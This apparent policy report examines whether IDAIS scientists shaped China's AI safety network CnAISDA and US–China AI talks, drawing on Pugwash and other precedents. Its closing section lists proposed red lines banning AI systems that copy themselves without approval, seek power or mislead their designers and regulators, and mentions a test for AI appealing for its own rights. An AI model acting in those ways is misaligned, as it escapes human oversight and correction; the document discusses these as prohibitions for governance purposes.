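| Name and first IDAIS statement | Earlier roles | Later roles |
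|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao, October 2023 | Dean at Tsinghua from 2004 | Dean of Tsinghua's College of AI; speaker at CnAISDA's launch in February 2025 |
| Xue Lan, by March 2024 | Chair of the national AI governance committee, which issued ethical norms in September 2021 | Still chair in mid-2026; speaker at CnAISDA's launch |
| Fu Ying, March 2024 | Vice minister of foreign affairs; led work on AI principles by 2019 | Public champion of CnAISDA from February 2025 |
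| Zeng Yi, October 2023 | Adviser to UN agencies from 2020 | Founding dean of Beijing-AISI from 2024; expert at CnAISDA |

Yao depends least on official titles and has no known ministry post. He spent thirty years at American universities before moving to Tsinghua, where he created a selective undergraduate programme whose graduates have founded leading AI companies. According to Sheehan, he began to mention AI safety in public talks around 2020, then more often and more urgently in 2023. Xi Jinping sent him a public letter of praise in 2024, but it was for his scientific work. Nothing in Yao's later career looks like a result of attending the dialogues.

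Xue's committee published its ethical norms in 2021, including a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from mid-2026, still lists him as chair. The chair is a formal national post, so at least four signatories from outside government have held a national or international AI post: Xue, Bengio, Zeng and Kwok-Yan Lam of Singapore. Xue held his post before the dialogues, so they cannot explain his appointment.

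Fu's influence comes mostly from her former post at the foreign ministry. By 2019, when her centre at Tsinghua began talks with the Brookings Institution, she had left the ministry and was leading work on principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. She is honorary dean of Xue's research institute at Tsinghua, the Institute for AI International Governance. According to Asia Society, the ministry has little technical capacity of its own, so it depends heavily on outside experts, including this institute. Fu and Xue therefore have a regular way outside IDAIS to reach diplomats.

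Zeng has the most posts. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as a board member of the national AI governance committee and of the AI group within China's national committee on science and technology ethics. Xue chairs the same governance committee, though the various English translations of its name make it look like several bodies. Zeng was a member by March 2025 and may well have joined years earlier.

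His post at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) fits the transmission explanation better because it came after he signed the Oxford statement. Asia Society says the institute began in February 2025, but *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, gives September 2024. The earlier date is more likely because the institute received a delegation from its British counterpart in October 2024.

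Zeng was therefore running a safety institute within about a year of his first dialogue. But he already directed a research centre on AI ethics and had years of international experience, and as founding dean he may have proposed the institute himself. There is no public account of why the authorities chose him. Beijing-AISI serves only the city, though Beijing has a status similar to a province's.

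### From Bletchley to Paris

Chinese scientists had several opportunities in 2023 to discuss extreme AI risks with foreign colleagues. In May, some of them signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In October, Yao and Xue published a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warning that unchecked AI could lead to large-scale loss of life, and Yao and Zeng attended the first IDAIS meeting. In November, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led a delegation of academics to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes.

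For the next seven months there was no public sign that China would set up its own AI safety institute. Chinese representatives went to the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign the statement in which other countries agreed to develop a network of institutes. The idea of a Chinese institute first came up prominently in June, at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference. Max Tegmark, who had signed the Oxford statement, raised it on a panel, and several of the Chinese speakers welcomed it, according to the Carnegie Endowment study *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

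In July, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang publicly argued that China should have an AI safety institute and join the growing network, according to *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, which Elmgren and Guest published later that year. Both men had convened IDAIS, so this is a clear case of dialogue participants pressing for an official body. Yao also warned Chinese audiences about the risk itself, saying at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month that humans had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that it would eliminate them if they did nothing.

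At a leadership meeting that same month, the Third Plenum, the Communist Party called for a system to supervise AI safety. Sheehan notes that the call appeared beside measures on food, drugs and biological hazards, which suggests that leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. But the Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security". The official explanation mentioned jobs and privacy but not the loss of control over advanced systems. Supporters of an institute could cite the plenum's call, although the plenum did not commit to creating one.

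Rival groups then began to compete for the role. A body in Shanghai had launched in July, and Beijing-AISI followed in September. Elmgren and Guest thought that both were seeking promotion to the national level, and that the abbreviation "Beijing-AISI" was part of that effort. Several websites also appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

Zeng seems to have been especially active. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The second name is a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, and he used it five months before CnAISDA launched. He may have known what the government was planning or been trying to get his own version accepted first.

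The international network of safety institutes had ten members when it first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and China was not one of them. Individual Chinese experts attended some sessions. Elmgren and Guest suggested that Beijing was hesitating partly because it would be embarrassing to copy a British and American invention and then not be invited.

CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. The hosts were Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. Fu did much of the public explaining, in Paris and in a newspaper article, where she presented CnAISDA as China's equivalent of the institutes abroad. She also disagreed openly with Bengio, her fellow signatory, about whether publishing advanced models for anyone to download is dangerous, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find.

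### An institute made of other institutes

CnAISDA is a network of organisations that already existed. DigiChina lists eight members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng works
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
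- the China Center for Information Industry Development, another research body under the industry ministry

Neither Beijing-AISI nor its Shanghai rival is on the list. Singer and colleagues think a network suited the government because it removed the need to choose among rivals. CnAISDA does, however, include Zeng among its experts.

Some of the members also helped organise the dialogues. The Beijing Academy was closely involved in the first three IDAIS meetings, according to Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (2024), and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the fourth. But IDAIS did not necessarily bring them together, since they are among China's main centres of AI research and a government looking for experts would probably have chosen most of them anyway.

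One person, Wei Kai, held his official role first. Wei, who heads CAICT's AI institute, was one of CnAISDA's experts before he signed his first IDAIS statement in July 2025. His official role may have led to the invitation.

The network's connection to the state is unclear. It does not seem to be a government office, though some of its members belong to ministries. Fu wrote that it had government support, and an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed this, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 AI Frontiers article by Singer and his co-authors. No one has said publicly which department supervises it.

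CnAISDA had no named director when it launched. Later in 2025 it still had no dedicated staff or budget, and its website was only in English. Its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. This makes it hard to say how much power membership gives its experts. Yao and Xue are clearly influential in China, but they would be even without CnAISDA.

Unlike the British institute, which tests advanced models, CnAISDA has no testing duties of its own, but some of its members run tests. CAICT has a platform that checks AI systems for problems such as gender bias and violent content, and one of its tests appears to look for AI systems that appeal for their own rights. The Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with Concordia AI in 2025 on a framework for managing extreme risks, and they published test results for Chinese and foreign models. Asia Society found in mid-2026 that members still tested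 models and the network did not.

CnAISDA became more active in Shanghai in July 2025, when it held panels with foreign experts on subjects such as how countries could verify an AI agreement. Chinese companies also renewed a set of voluntary safety commitments under its name. Seventeen companies had signed the original version in December 2024, but DeepSeek, one of the most prominent, was not among those that renewed them.

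### Did the scientists carry the idea into government?

Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. They credit "policy entrepreneurs" such as Yao, Xue and Fu, who used their existing contacts in government and abroad to promote CnAISDA. They argue that CnAISDA shows that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty or a formal international organisation.

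This study is the most detailed public account of how CnAISDA came about, and it gives Chinese sources serious weight. But interviews may overstate the influence of insiders, who tend to remember their own efforts and didn't see the discussions inside ministries. The authors were also close to the dialogues. Guest co-wrote the 2023 guide for dialogue organisers with Fynn Heide, and Carnegie's president signed the Venice statement. This doesn't make the study wrong, but it is a reason for a little caution about its more optimistic conclusions.

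The idea of a national institute came from abroad, and within eight months of the Bletchley summit Yao and Zhang were asking for a Chinese one. Their advocacy is good evidence that participants helped spread the idea. But a Chinese vice minister attended the summit, so the government did not need IDAIS to learn that safety institutes existed. By February 2025 ten jurisdictions had safety institutes, and China would have had reasons to follow even without Yao and Zhang's advocacy.

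CnAISDA also departed from the British and American model by leaving out testing, which was central to those institutes. Its launch document proposed scientific agreement on red lines and early-warning thresholds for AI that might cause a catastrophe. The IDAIS statement from Beijing eleven months earlier had been about red lines, so the dialogue may well have influenced the text. But institutes led by Yao and Xue hosted the launch, so the document shows what the scientists wanted and is much weaker evidence of what the government had accepted.

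Human control is a better example of an idea reaching the top of the Chinese system. Xue's committee called for it in 2021, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used nearly the same words in October 2023. Sheehan thinks the initiative echoed the committee. If Sheehan is right, Xue, who later joined the dialogues, helped put a safety principle into national policy through a post he already held. This supports the prior-standing explanation more than the idea that the dialogues changed Chinese policy.

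The Carnegie study also points to the Chinese companies' safety commitments, which closely resemble those that international companies made in Seoul in May 2024. The foreign model again came from an official summit, and CAICT's industry alliance organised the Chinese version. It is also unclear how much the companies changed their practices. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

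Singer and colleagues are more tentative about whether the CnAISDA group influenced China's top leaders. They think it may have influenced the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI. The official summary of that session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. The timing is consistent with such influence, but the Party had already called for safety supervision in July 2024.

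China's leaders could also hear about extreme risks from other scientists. Gao Wen, who directs a major state-backed laboratory, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on how an AI system might improve itself until humans lost control. According to Sheehan, as of August 2024 he was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI. So at least one senior scientist with access to the leadership was raising concerns about catastrophe before IDAIS began.

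### A seat at the table

A less flattering explanation is that Beijing mainly wanted to take part in international discussions. Chinese officials have often worried that other countries would make rules for AI without them. Sheehan offered this as one possible reason China attended Bletchley and signed its declaration, which imposed no new obligations. DigiChina's analysts took a similar view of CnAISDA, which appeared after the institutes' network had met without China as a member.

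CnAISDA's design fits this explanation well. It launched in Paris with an English website, says its purpose is to represent China in dialogue with foreign institutes, and has no power over Chinese developers. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest this may reflect a wish to emphasise safety abroad and growth at home.

They also largely accept the point about motive, which narrows the disagreement. They think the government's support probably came mainly from a wish to participate globally. Yao and his colleagues seem to have been sincerely worried about AI, and the government had a diplomatic use for people whom foreign scientists trusted. The scientists could get a national body because it served a purpose officials already had.

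If so, CnAISDA is also a good example of borrowed authority, since it gave eminent people a visible role without a budget or staff. Beijing-AISI is a weaker example, because it appears to evaluate Chinese models and so presumably has some resources. By mid-2026 the government had not given CnAISDA testing powers or made developers act on its members' findings.

CnAISDA has also not clearly made American officials more willing to listen to China. According to Asia Society, they had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community by mid-2026, even at international meetings that both sides attended.

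### The official talks with the United States

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met the previous year. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that American officials complained about China's misuse of AI and Chinese officials about American restrictions. The talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

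Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Soon afterwards, Asia Society's analysts wrote that Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory had no formal authority to negotiate. But they thought these four were the most likely source of the technical knowledge and trust that the talks would need. They planned to watch whether Zeng joined the Chinese team, as a sign of how Beijing would approach the dialogue.

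There is no public evidence that he joined the dialogue. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports a statement from China's commerce ministry that Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set it up within their existing trade negotiations. The statement names no scientists. The first session was held during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round in November, according to *Urgent* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. It is unclear whether that round took place or who attended.

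The choice of the trade channel may help explain why the scientists are missing. Fu and Xue are closest to the foreign ministry, which led the Chinese side in Geneva but not in the new talks. The first session was also part of a larger negotiation about tariffs and investment, where a technical expert might have had little to do. A scientist could still have advised the delegation privately, and governments rarely publish the names of everyone who attends.

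Later sessions may need more technical help. In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could contribute to that exchange, but CnAISDA itself could add little. Asia Society's analysts hoped the talks would push China to concentrate its testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA's members and give those members more power.

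Ideas can also move from unofficial meetings into official talks without any scientist joining a delegation. After Beijing cut off military talks in 2022, American officials used unofficial dialogues to try out ideas for restoring them, then negotiated through formal channels, according to Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on Biden's National Security Council. She described this in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), a report from the San Diego public broadcaster KPBS. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, said years of unofficial discussion made possible the 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan took part in such discussions and may overrate them, but Beran was describing her own government's methods.

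Trump and Xi discussed human control again when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported Bessent's statement that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The dialogues' signatories would welcome both statements. But Xi's wording is weak evidence that IDAIS influenced the talks, because it closely follows his 2023 initiative and the norms that Xue's committee wrote in 2021.

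## What do earlier cases show about experts who took office?

Experts can change policy once they are inside government. Studies of marine scientists around the Mediterranean and economists in emerging markets give fairly good evidence of this, though those experts worked in ministries and central banks with real power. The evidence is weaker for people who went from unofficial dialogues into office. Scientists from the Pugwash conferences took office, as did Israelis and Palestinians from workshops run by the Harvard psychologist Herbert Kelman, but many of them already had political connections when they attended.

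In every case, the government may have appointed experts who favoured a policy it already wanted, so that they seem to have caused a decision others had made before they arrived. Researchers can check whether policy changed only after the appointment, or compare governments that had such experts with governments that did not. Both checks help, but neither is conclusive, because a government becoming interested in a subject may well appoint experts first and change policy later.

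### Pugwash and the Kennedy administration

The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat founded the Pugwash conferences, first held in 1957 in the Canadian village of that name. Scientists were supposed to attend as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes the first meeting as a rare channel between scientists from East and West, and the later ones as a forum for unofficial nuclear diplomacy.

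The sixth conference, in Moscow, is the best example of participants taking office soon afterwards. It opened in late November 1960, less than three weeks after John F. Kennedy was elected US president. The American participants included two professors from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the engineer Jerome Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow. By the end of January, Wiesner was Kennedy's science adviser and Rostow his deputy national security adviser.

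Pugwash almost certainly did not get them these jobs, because both men had advised Kennedy before they went to the Moscow conference. Wiesner had also sat on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee. Around 1960 both men took part in a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control. Its other members included McGeorge Bundy, who became Kennedy's national security adviser and Rostow's boss, and Henry Kissinger, who took the same post under Richard Nixon in 1969.

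Their prospects in Washington probably made them more interesting to their hosts. In Moscow they met Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, and raised the case of two American airmen whom the Soviet Union had held since shooting down their aircraft that July. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, freed the airmen within days of Kennedy's inauguration. He had his own reasons for the timing, and later said he had delayed their release to avoid helping Nixon in the election. Still, the meeting let two future officials speak privately with a Soviet official before they had any authority.

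Attending Pugwash conferences also carried a risk. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, recall that American critics called Pugwash a Communist front, and cite a Senate subcommittee's 1961 report on the conferences. Pugwash's funding added to the risk. In September 1960 newspapers quoted Cyrus Eaton, the industrialist who had paid for early meetings, as saying that "his" conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. According to Sachse, in *Patronage Impossible*, this finally led senior American scientists to distance themselves from him. Wiesner and Rostow were still appointed to their posts, which suggests that their standing at home was secure enough to survive the association.

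An official post could also make it harder to take part in dialogue. In the early 1960s the State Department barred advisory board members of the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. At other times American delegates stayed in close touch with the White House because this made foreign colleagues take them more seriously, so official connections helped give the dialogue its value.

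### What Pugwash changed in Moscow

The historical case for Pugwash depends more on the Soviet Union than on Kennedy's appointments. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made the argument most fully in *Unarmed Forces*, his 1999 book on scientists and physicians who worked across the Cold War divide. Kraft and colleagues say he credits Pugwash with a role in preparing the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles.

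The ABM Treaty is the clearer example, because the Americans first had to change their Soviet colleagues' minds. Many Soviet participants thought missile defence was obviously good because it would save lives, but the American scientists argued that it was dangerous. If each side knows the other can still retaliate after a surprise attack, neither has much reason to strike first. A defence that could stop most of the missiles that survive such an attack removes that assurance, and the other side will probably build more missiles to overcome it.

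The Americans made this case repeatedly at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group, which met in Moscow in December 1967. The Americans at that meeting included Wiesner, Kissinger and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, and their hosts included Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group. The two governments signed the treaty four and a half years later.

Evangelista had unusually good sources on the Soviet side. He worked in the archives of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the foreign ministry, so he could look for foreign arguments in Soviet documents. Part of his explanation is that outsiders in a centralised system have few ways to reach decision-makers, but one persuaded leader can change policy quickly. Scientists in the United States could get a hearing much more easily, but they then had to win over Congress, the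 military and the public, often more than once.

This evidence answers the worry about selection fairly well. The Soviet participants disagreed with the Americans at first, so the Soviet government is very unlikely to have chosen them for sharing the American view. But the state decided who could travel, and its leaders may have come to support the treaty for other reasons. Missile defences were expensive and might not have worked, and the American programme was so unpopular that it barely survived a Senate vote in 1969.

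The sources also have biases. Evangelista found particular value in a 1972 report in which Millionshchikov tried to justify continued government support for the Soviet Pugwash group. Millionshchikov had an incentive to stress the group's achievements, as the organisers of any dialogue do when they apply for money.

Historians disagree about how much all this mattered. Kraft and colleagues write that Pugwash arguably had an indirect influence on the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. Many of the relevant records remain classified, and informal talks leave few traces anyway. According to the publisher's summary of Evangelista's book, many observers think the activists' influence was negligible. A review in Physics Today, *Unarmed Forces*, calls his case for their influence powerful but notes that officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs.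 In *Transnational organizations and the Cold War* (2010), Evangelista allowed that the role of such groups may seem minor but maintained that much evidence suggests they helped keep the Cold War from turning hot.

The proposals that reached the superpowers' policies left both arsenals in place. In the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates both started from deterrence, while Japanese participants wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Lodovica Clavarino, one of the reviewers in the 2019 forum, adds that governments also influenced the meetings, since authoritarian ones used their scientists to pursue state interests there. China controlled its Pugwash delegation for this purpose.

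The best-supported part of the Pugwash story therefore involves hardly any appointments. Soviet scientists who already had access to the leadership heard an argument abroad, came to accept it and repeated it at home. The most striking American case is Kissinger, who helped negotiate the ABM Treaty a few years after discussing missile defence in Moscow. But he had been thinking about nuclear strategy since the 1950s, and Nixon had plenty of other reasons to choose him.

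### Negotiators from Kelman's workshops

Kelman wanted his participants to have political influence. He describes his method, interactive problem solving, as an unofficial approach to long and often violent conflicts between groups with different identities. It drew on social psychology and the work of John Burton, an Australian diplomat turned scholar. A handful of Israelis and Palestinians met privately for a few days, and academics guided the discussion. The participants first explained what their own side needed and feared, then looked for ideas that both sides could live with. Nobody had a mandate to negotiate, but Kelman hoped the participants would take what they learned back into politics.

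In 1990 Kelman and the social psychologist Nadim Rouhana began a series of meetings that brought the same Israelis and Palestinians together repeatedly. Official peace talks opened in Madrid the following year. Kelman reported that four of the six original Palestinian members then took important positions connected with the negotiations, and that several Israeli members became ambassadors or joined the cabinet after the Labour Party won the 1992 election. Members of this group took such positions at a much higher rate than the IDAIS signatories.

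Kelman (1995), in *Contributions of an unofficial conflict resolution effort to the Israeli-Palestinian breakthrough*, argued that this work had helped prepare the way for the Oslo agreement of 1993, in which Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) recognised each other. In his view, the workshops had trained people who could negotiate productively, supplied information and ideas for the talks, and helped create a political mood in which a new relationship seemed possible.

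He treated the workshops as one of many unofficial efforts and did not suggest that they could have produced an agreement without changes in the two sides' interests. The end of the Cold War and the 1991 Gulf War had left the PLO short of money and allies, and Israel had a new government that was more willing to compromise.

The way Kelman chose participants makes their later careers weak evidence of the workshops' effect. He looked for people who were politically influential or likely to become so. If he judged well, many of them would have entered office without attending a workshop. The Palestinian delegation at Madrid also came from a small pool, because Israel would accept only residents of the West Bank and Gaza who were not formally PLO officials. On the Israeli side, the election is enough to explain the timing of the appointments. Labour politicians and their allies were more likely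 to attend such meetings than members of the outgoing Likud government, and a Labour prime minister would appoint from the same group.

A better test would compare negotiators who had attended the workshops with colleagues who had not. If the first group proposed different terms or got on better with the other side, the workshops probably mattered, however those negotiators were appointed. Kelman's article is a practitioner's account and makes no such comparison.

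The Israeli government turned the Oslo talks from an unofficial channel into an official one, and the academics who began them did not have to enter government first. Two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, started meeting PLO representatives in Norway in January 1993. Israel's deputy foreign minister, Yossi Beilin, supported the meetings, and Israeli officials joined in May once the talks looked promising.

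Independent evaluations of Kelman's approach are scarce. Çuhadar and Dayton note in *Oslo and Its Aftermath* that most scholars of the peace process have concentrated on official negotiations and neglected unofficial ones. Their article addresses this gap by reporting what Israeli and Palestinian practitioners thought had worked and failed, but people who run workshops are not neutral judges of them. Kelman's Harvard programme had the same problem because, according to the Weatherhead Center's *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman*, most of its members had some experience of the Israeli–Palestinian workshops.

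In *Mediation and the Transformation of the Israeli–Palestinian Conflict*, Kriesberg compares mediators with great leverage, such as an American president, with unofficial facilitators who had few resources, and sees them contributing in different ways at different stages. *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, a chapter by Saunders, Diamond and other practitioners, including Kelman, appeared in an American volume just before a more analytical chapter by Rouhana. Although Rouhana had helped to run the workshops, he argued that the field had yet to show how a change in a few participants' thinking affects a whole conflict.

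### Scientists in Mediterranean ministries

The political scientist Peter Haas studied a case where experts did gain authority. In *Introduction: epistemic communities and international policy coordination*, Haas (1992) calls such groups of experts epistemic communities and defines them as networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field that matters to policy. Members of a community share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. Two chemists who both measure pollution do not belong to the same community if they disagree about why pollution matters or what governments should do.

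In Haas's theory, leaders facing a complicated technical problem often do not know what their country's interests are, so they turn to specialists. The specialists explain the causes, suggest policies and identify points for negotiation, which affects what the government thinks it wants. Their influence lasts longest when members of their network get permanent jobs in the administration.

He had developed the argument from efforts to clean up the Mediterranean. In 1975 the coastal states agreed on the Mediterranean Action Plan, a joint programme for monitoring and reducing pollution. They included governments hostile to each other, such as Israel and several Arab states. The United Nations Environment Programme ran the plan and paid for equipment, training and research, much of it in poorer countries. This funding strengthened the position of marine scientists at home, and some of them joined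 or advised the environment ministries that governments were then creating.

Haas (1989), in *Do regimes matter?*, found that the plan had empowered these experts, who then redirected their governments towards new objectives. He compared countries and found that where members of the network were more firmly established in government, governments tended to adopt tougher pollution controls and support the plan more actively.

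Algeria and Egypt matter most to the selection problem because their positions changed. Algeria's government had been suspicious of environmental rules, which it feared would hold back industry, but it became more supportive after experts with ties to the network gained influence over environmental policy. Its earlier opposition makes it less likely that the government simply hired people who already agreed with it.

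Haas could not rule out that a growing public or official interest in the environment led to both the experts' appointments and the new policy. He had fewer than twenty countries to compare, and they differed in wealth, industry and politics as well as in the strength of their experts. He could trace the sequence of events within each country, but could not isolate the experts' effect as an experiment would.

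Policy can also change without the sea getting cleaner, since governments can pass laws and attend meetings while factories and towns go on discharging waste. Frantzi, in *International environmental regime effectiveness*, calls the plan's effectiveness ambiguous and notes that any judgment of it depends on one's viewpoint. Haas gives good evidence of why states cooperated, but less evidence of what the cooperation achieved.

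Even so, this is the best precedent for the transmission explanation, in which experts carry ideas from international meetings into government. The international programme came first and helped the experts gain influence at home. But the programme was official, and it gave them money and equipment as well as contacts.

### Economists in charge of money

Economists in finance ministries offer a larger comparison. From the late 1970s, many emerging markets liberalised their capital accounts, meaning they relaxed controls on money entering and leaving the country for investment. *Neoliberal Economists and Capital Account Liberalization in Emerging Markets* (Chwieroth, 2007) examines whether policymakers' beliefs helped to explain this change.

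Beliefs are hard to measure, so Chwieroth looked at where officials had studied instead. Some university departments, several of them in the United States, were known for teaching strongly free-market economics. He recorded which finance ministers and central bank governors had trained there. He then tested statistically whether governments with such officials were more likely to remove controls, allowing for other influences on the decision. He found that they were, especially when several of these economists worked as a team.

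An advantage of using education is that ministers usually finished their degrees many years before taking office, so the policy cannot have caused the training. If Chwieroth had relied on ministers' speeches instead, he might have counted people who adopted free-market language only because their government had already changed course.

But the timing of the degree doesn't explain why the government chose that person. A president who has decided to open the economy will look for a minister who believes in it. A government short of foreign money may appoint an economist from a famous American department to reassure investors, and remove controls for the same reason. Researchers can adjust for economic conditions they can measure, but not for a president's private intentions. The clearest evidence would come from appointments that happened almost by accident, for instance after a minister's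 sudden death.

Peru and Colombia show that like-minded economists are not enough to keep a policy in place. According to Leiteritz's *Sustaining open capital accounts*, both countries had an elite group of free-market economists, similar economic problems and pressure from the International Monetary Fund. Both opened their capital accounts in the early 1990s, but Peru stayed open while Colombia brought back some restrictions. Leiteritz attributes the difference to relations between the state and business, which influenced which economic policies people in each country regarded as legitimate.

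This comparison is useful because the experts' beliefs were much the same in both places. Appointing them may have helped to start the reforms, but it could not determine how long the reforms lasted. A study that only covered events up to the early 1990s would have overstated the economists' influence.

### What applies to unpaid AI advisers

Most AI advisory posts carry different powers from the offices in these studies. The table shows which conditions are likely to apply to an unpaid AI adviser.

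| Condition | Earlier example | Does it apply to unpaid AI advisers? |
|---|---|---|
| Power to decide policy | Finance ministers and central bank governors | No |
| Staff and a budget | Environment ministries | Rarely |
| A mandate to negotiate | Palestinian delegates in the 1990s | No |
| Regular access to a national leader | Wiesner in the White House | For a few people |
| Like-minded colleagues in the same institution | Teams of economists | Sometimes |
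| Trusted contacts abroad | Pugwash scientists | Yes |
| A reputation that makes officials listen | All four cases | Yes |

Chwieroth's results are the hardest to apply here because a finance minister can change a rule, while an adviser has to persuade someone else to change it. Even if free-market economists caused liberalisation, scientists who meet a few times a year and write a report would probably have a much smaller effect.

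Haas and Chwieroth also both found that experts had influence where several people with similar views worked in the same government. The UN deliberately picks its 40 panel members from different countries and disciplines, so a single participant from a dialogue is unlikely to find colleagues there who already share their views. The chair of the International AI Safety Report has more freedom, because he can appoint senior advisers who share his understanding of the risks.

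AI researchers also agree on less than Haas's marine scientists did. Those scientists could measure metals and sewage in the water, although they still argued about causes and remedies. Researchers who worry about losing control of advanced AI are forecasting events that have mostly not happened, and respected colleagues dispute their forecasts. The people who sign the dialogues' statements may well form an epistemic community in Haas's sense, but a government can easily find other experts who give different advice.

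The lesson of Pugwash applies better to AI safety dialogues because it does not depend on participants holding formal power. A scientist whom officials already trust can bring home an argument from abroad and explain to foreign colleagues why it meets resistance. This seems especially relevant to China, where professors often advise ministries without holding government office. A search through lists of appointments could therefore miss the most influential participants.

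Advisers who keep their university jobs can often go on attending dialogues and speaking for themselves, which may be an advantage of being unpaid. Kelman's participants had a similar freedom to explore ideas that an official delegate would have found awkward to raise. But an advisory post does not guarantee that freedom, because the State Department's restrictions on Pugwash contacts in the 1960s applied to members of an advisory board.

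An unpaid post also reveals less about what the government wants. Giving a free-market economist the finance ministry is a serious commitment, so it is reasonable to suspect that the government had already chosen the policy. Adding a worried scientist to an advisory panel commits ministers to very little, and they may not intend to follow the advice. There is therefore less reason to suspect that the government already agreed with its AI advisers, but it is more likely to have appointed them mainly for their prestige.

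## Do the appointees bring the dialogues' proposals into official work?

The appointees rarely bring the dialogues' proposals into official work, judging by what the official bodies have published. Their reports raise many of the same concerns about advanced AI, but mostly leave out the specific rules that IDAIS signatories want, such as compulsory registration of powerful models and a legal basis for delaying their release. One reason is that three of the four main official products were never meant to recommend policy. The fourth, by the UN's High-Level Advisory Body, was, but its most successful recommendation was an international scientific panel, which no IDAIS statement had proposed.

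### What the signatories asked for

In Oxford in October 2023, the scientists asked governments to require registration of any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, and independent auditors to check developers' security. The text that CHAI published also proposes red lines that an AI system must never cross. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. But the signatories did not specify where the lines should be.

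The Beijing signatories did so five months later. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
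- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

The ban on deception protects the other four, because a safety test is of little use if the system can hide what it can do. To enforce the bans, the Beijing signatories also proposed that countries get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met a common standard. The burden of proof would be on developers rather than regulators, so developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines.

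In Venice that September, the scientists worked out what regulators should do before a system gets close to a red line. Their safety assurance framework, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), has roughly four stages:

1. Regulators set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line.
2. Models below the thresholds need only limited testing.
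3. The developer of a model above them submits a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or release.
4. Monitoring continues after release, and automatic checks shut the model down if someone runs it in conditions that the safety case did not cover.

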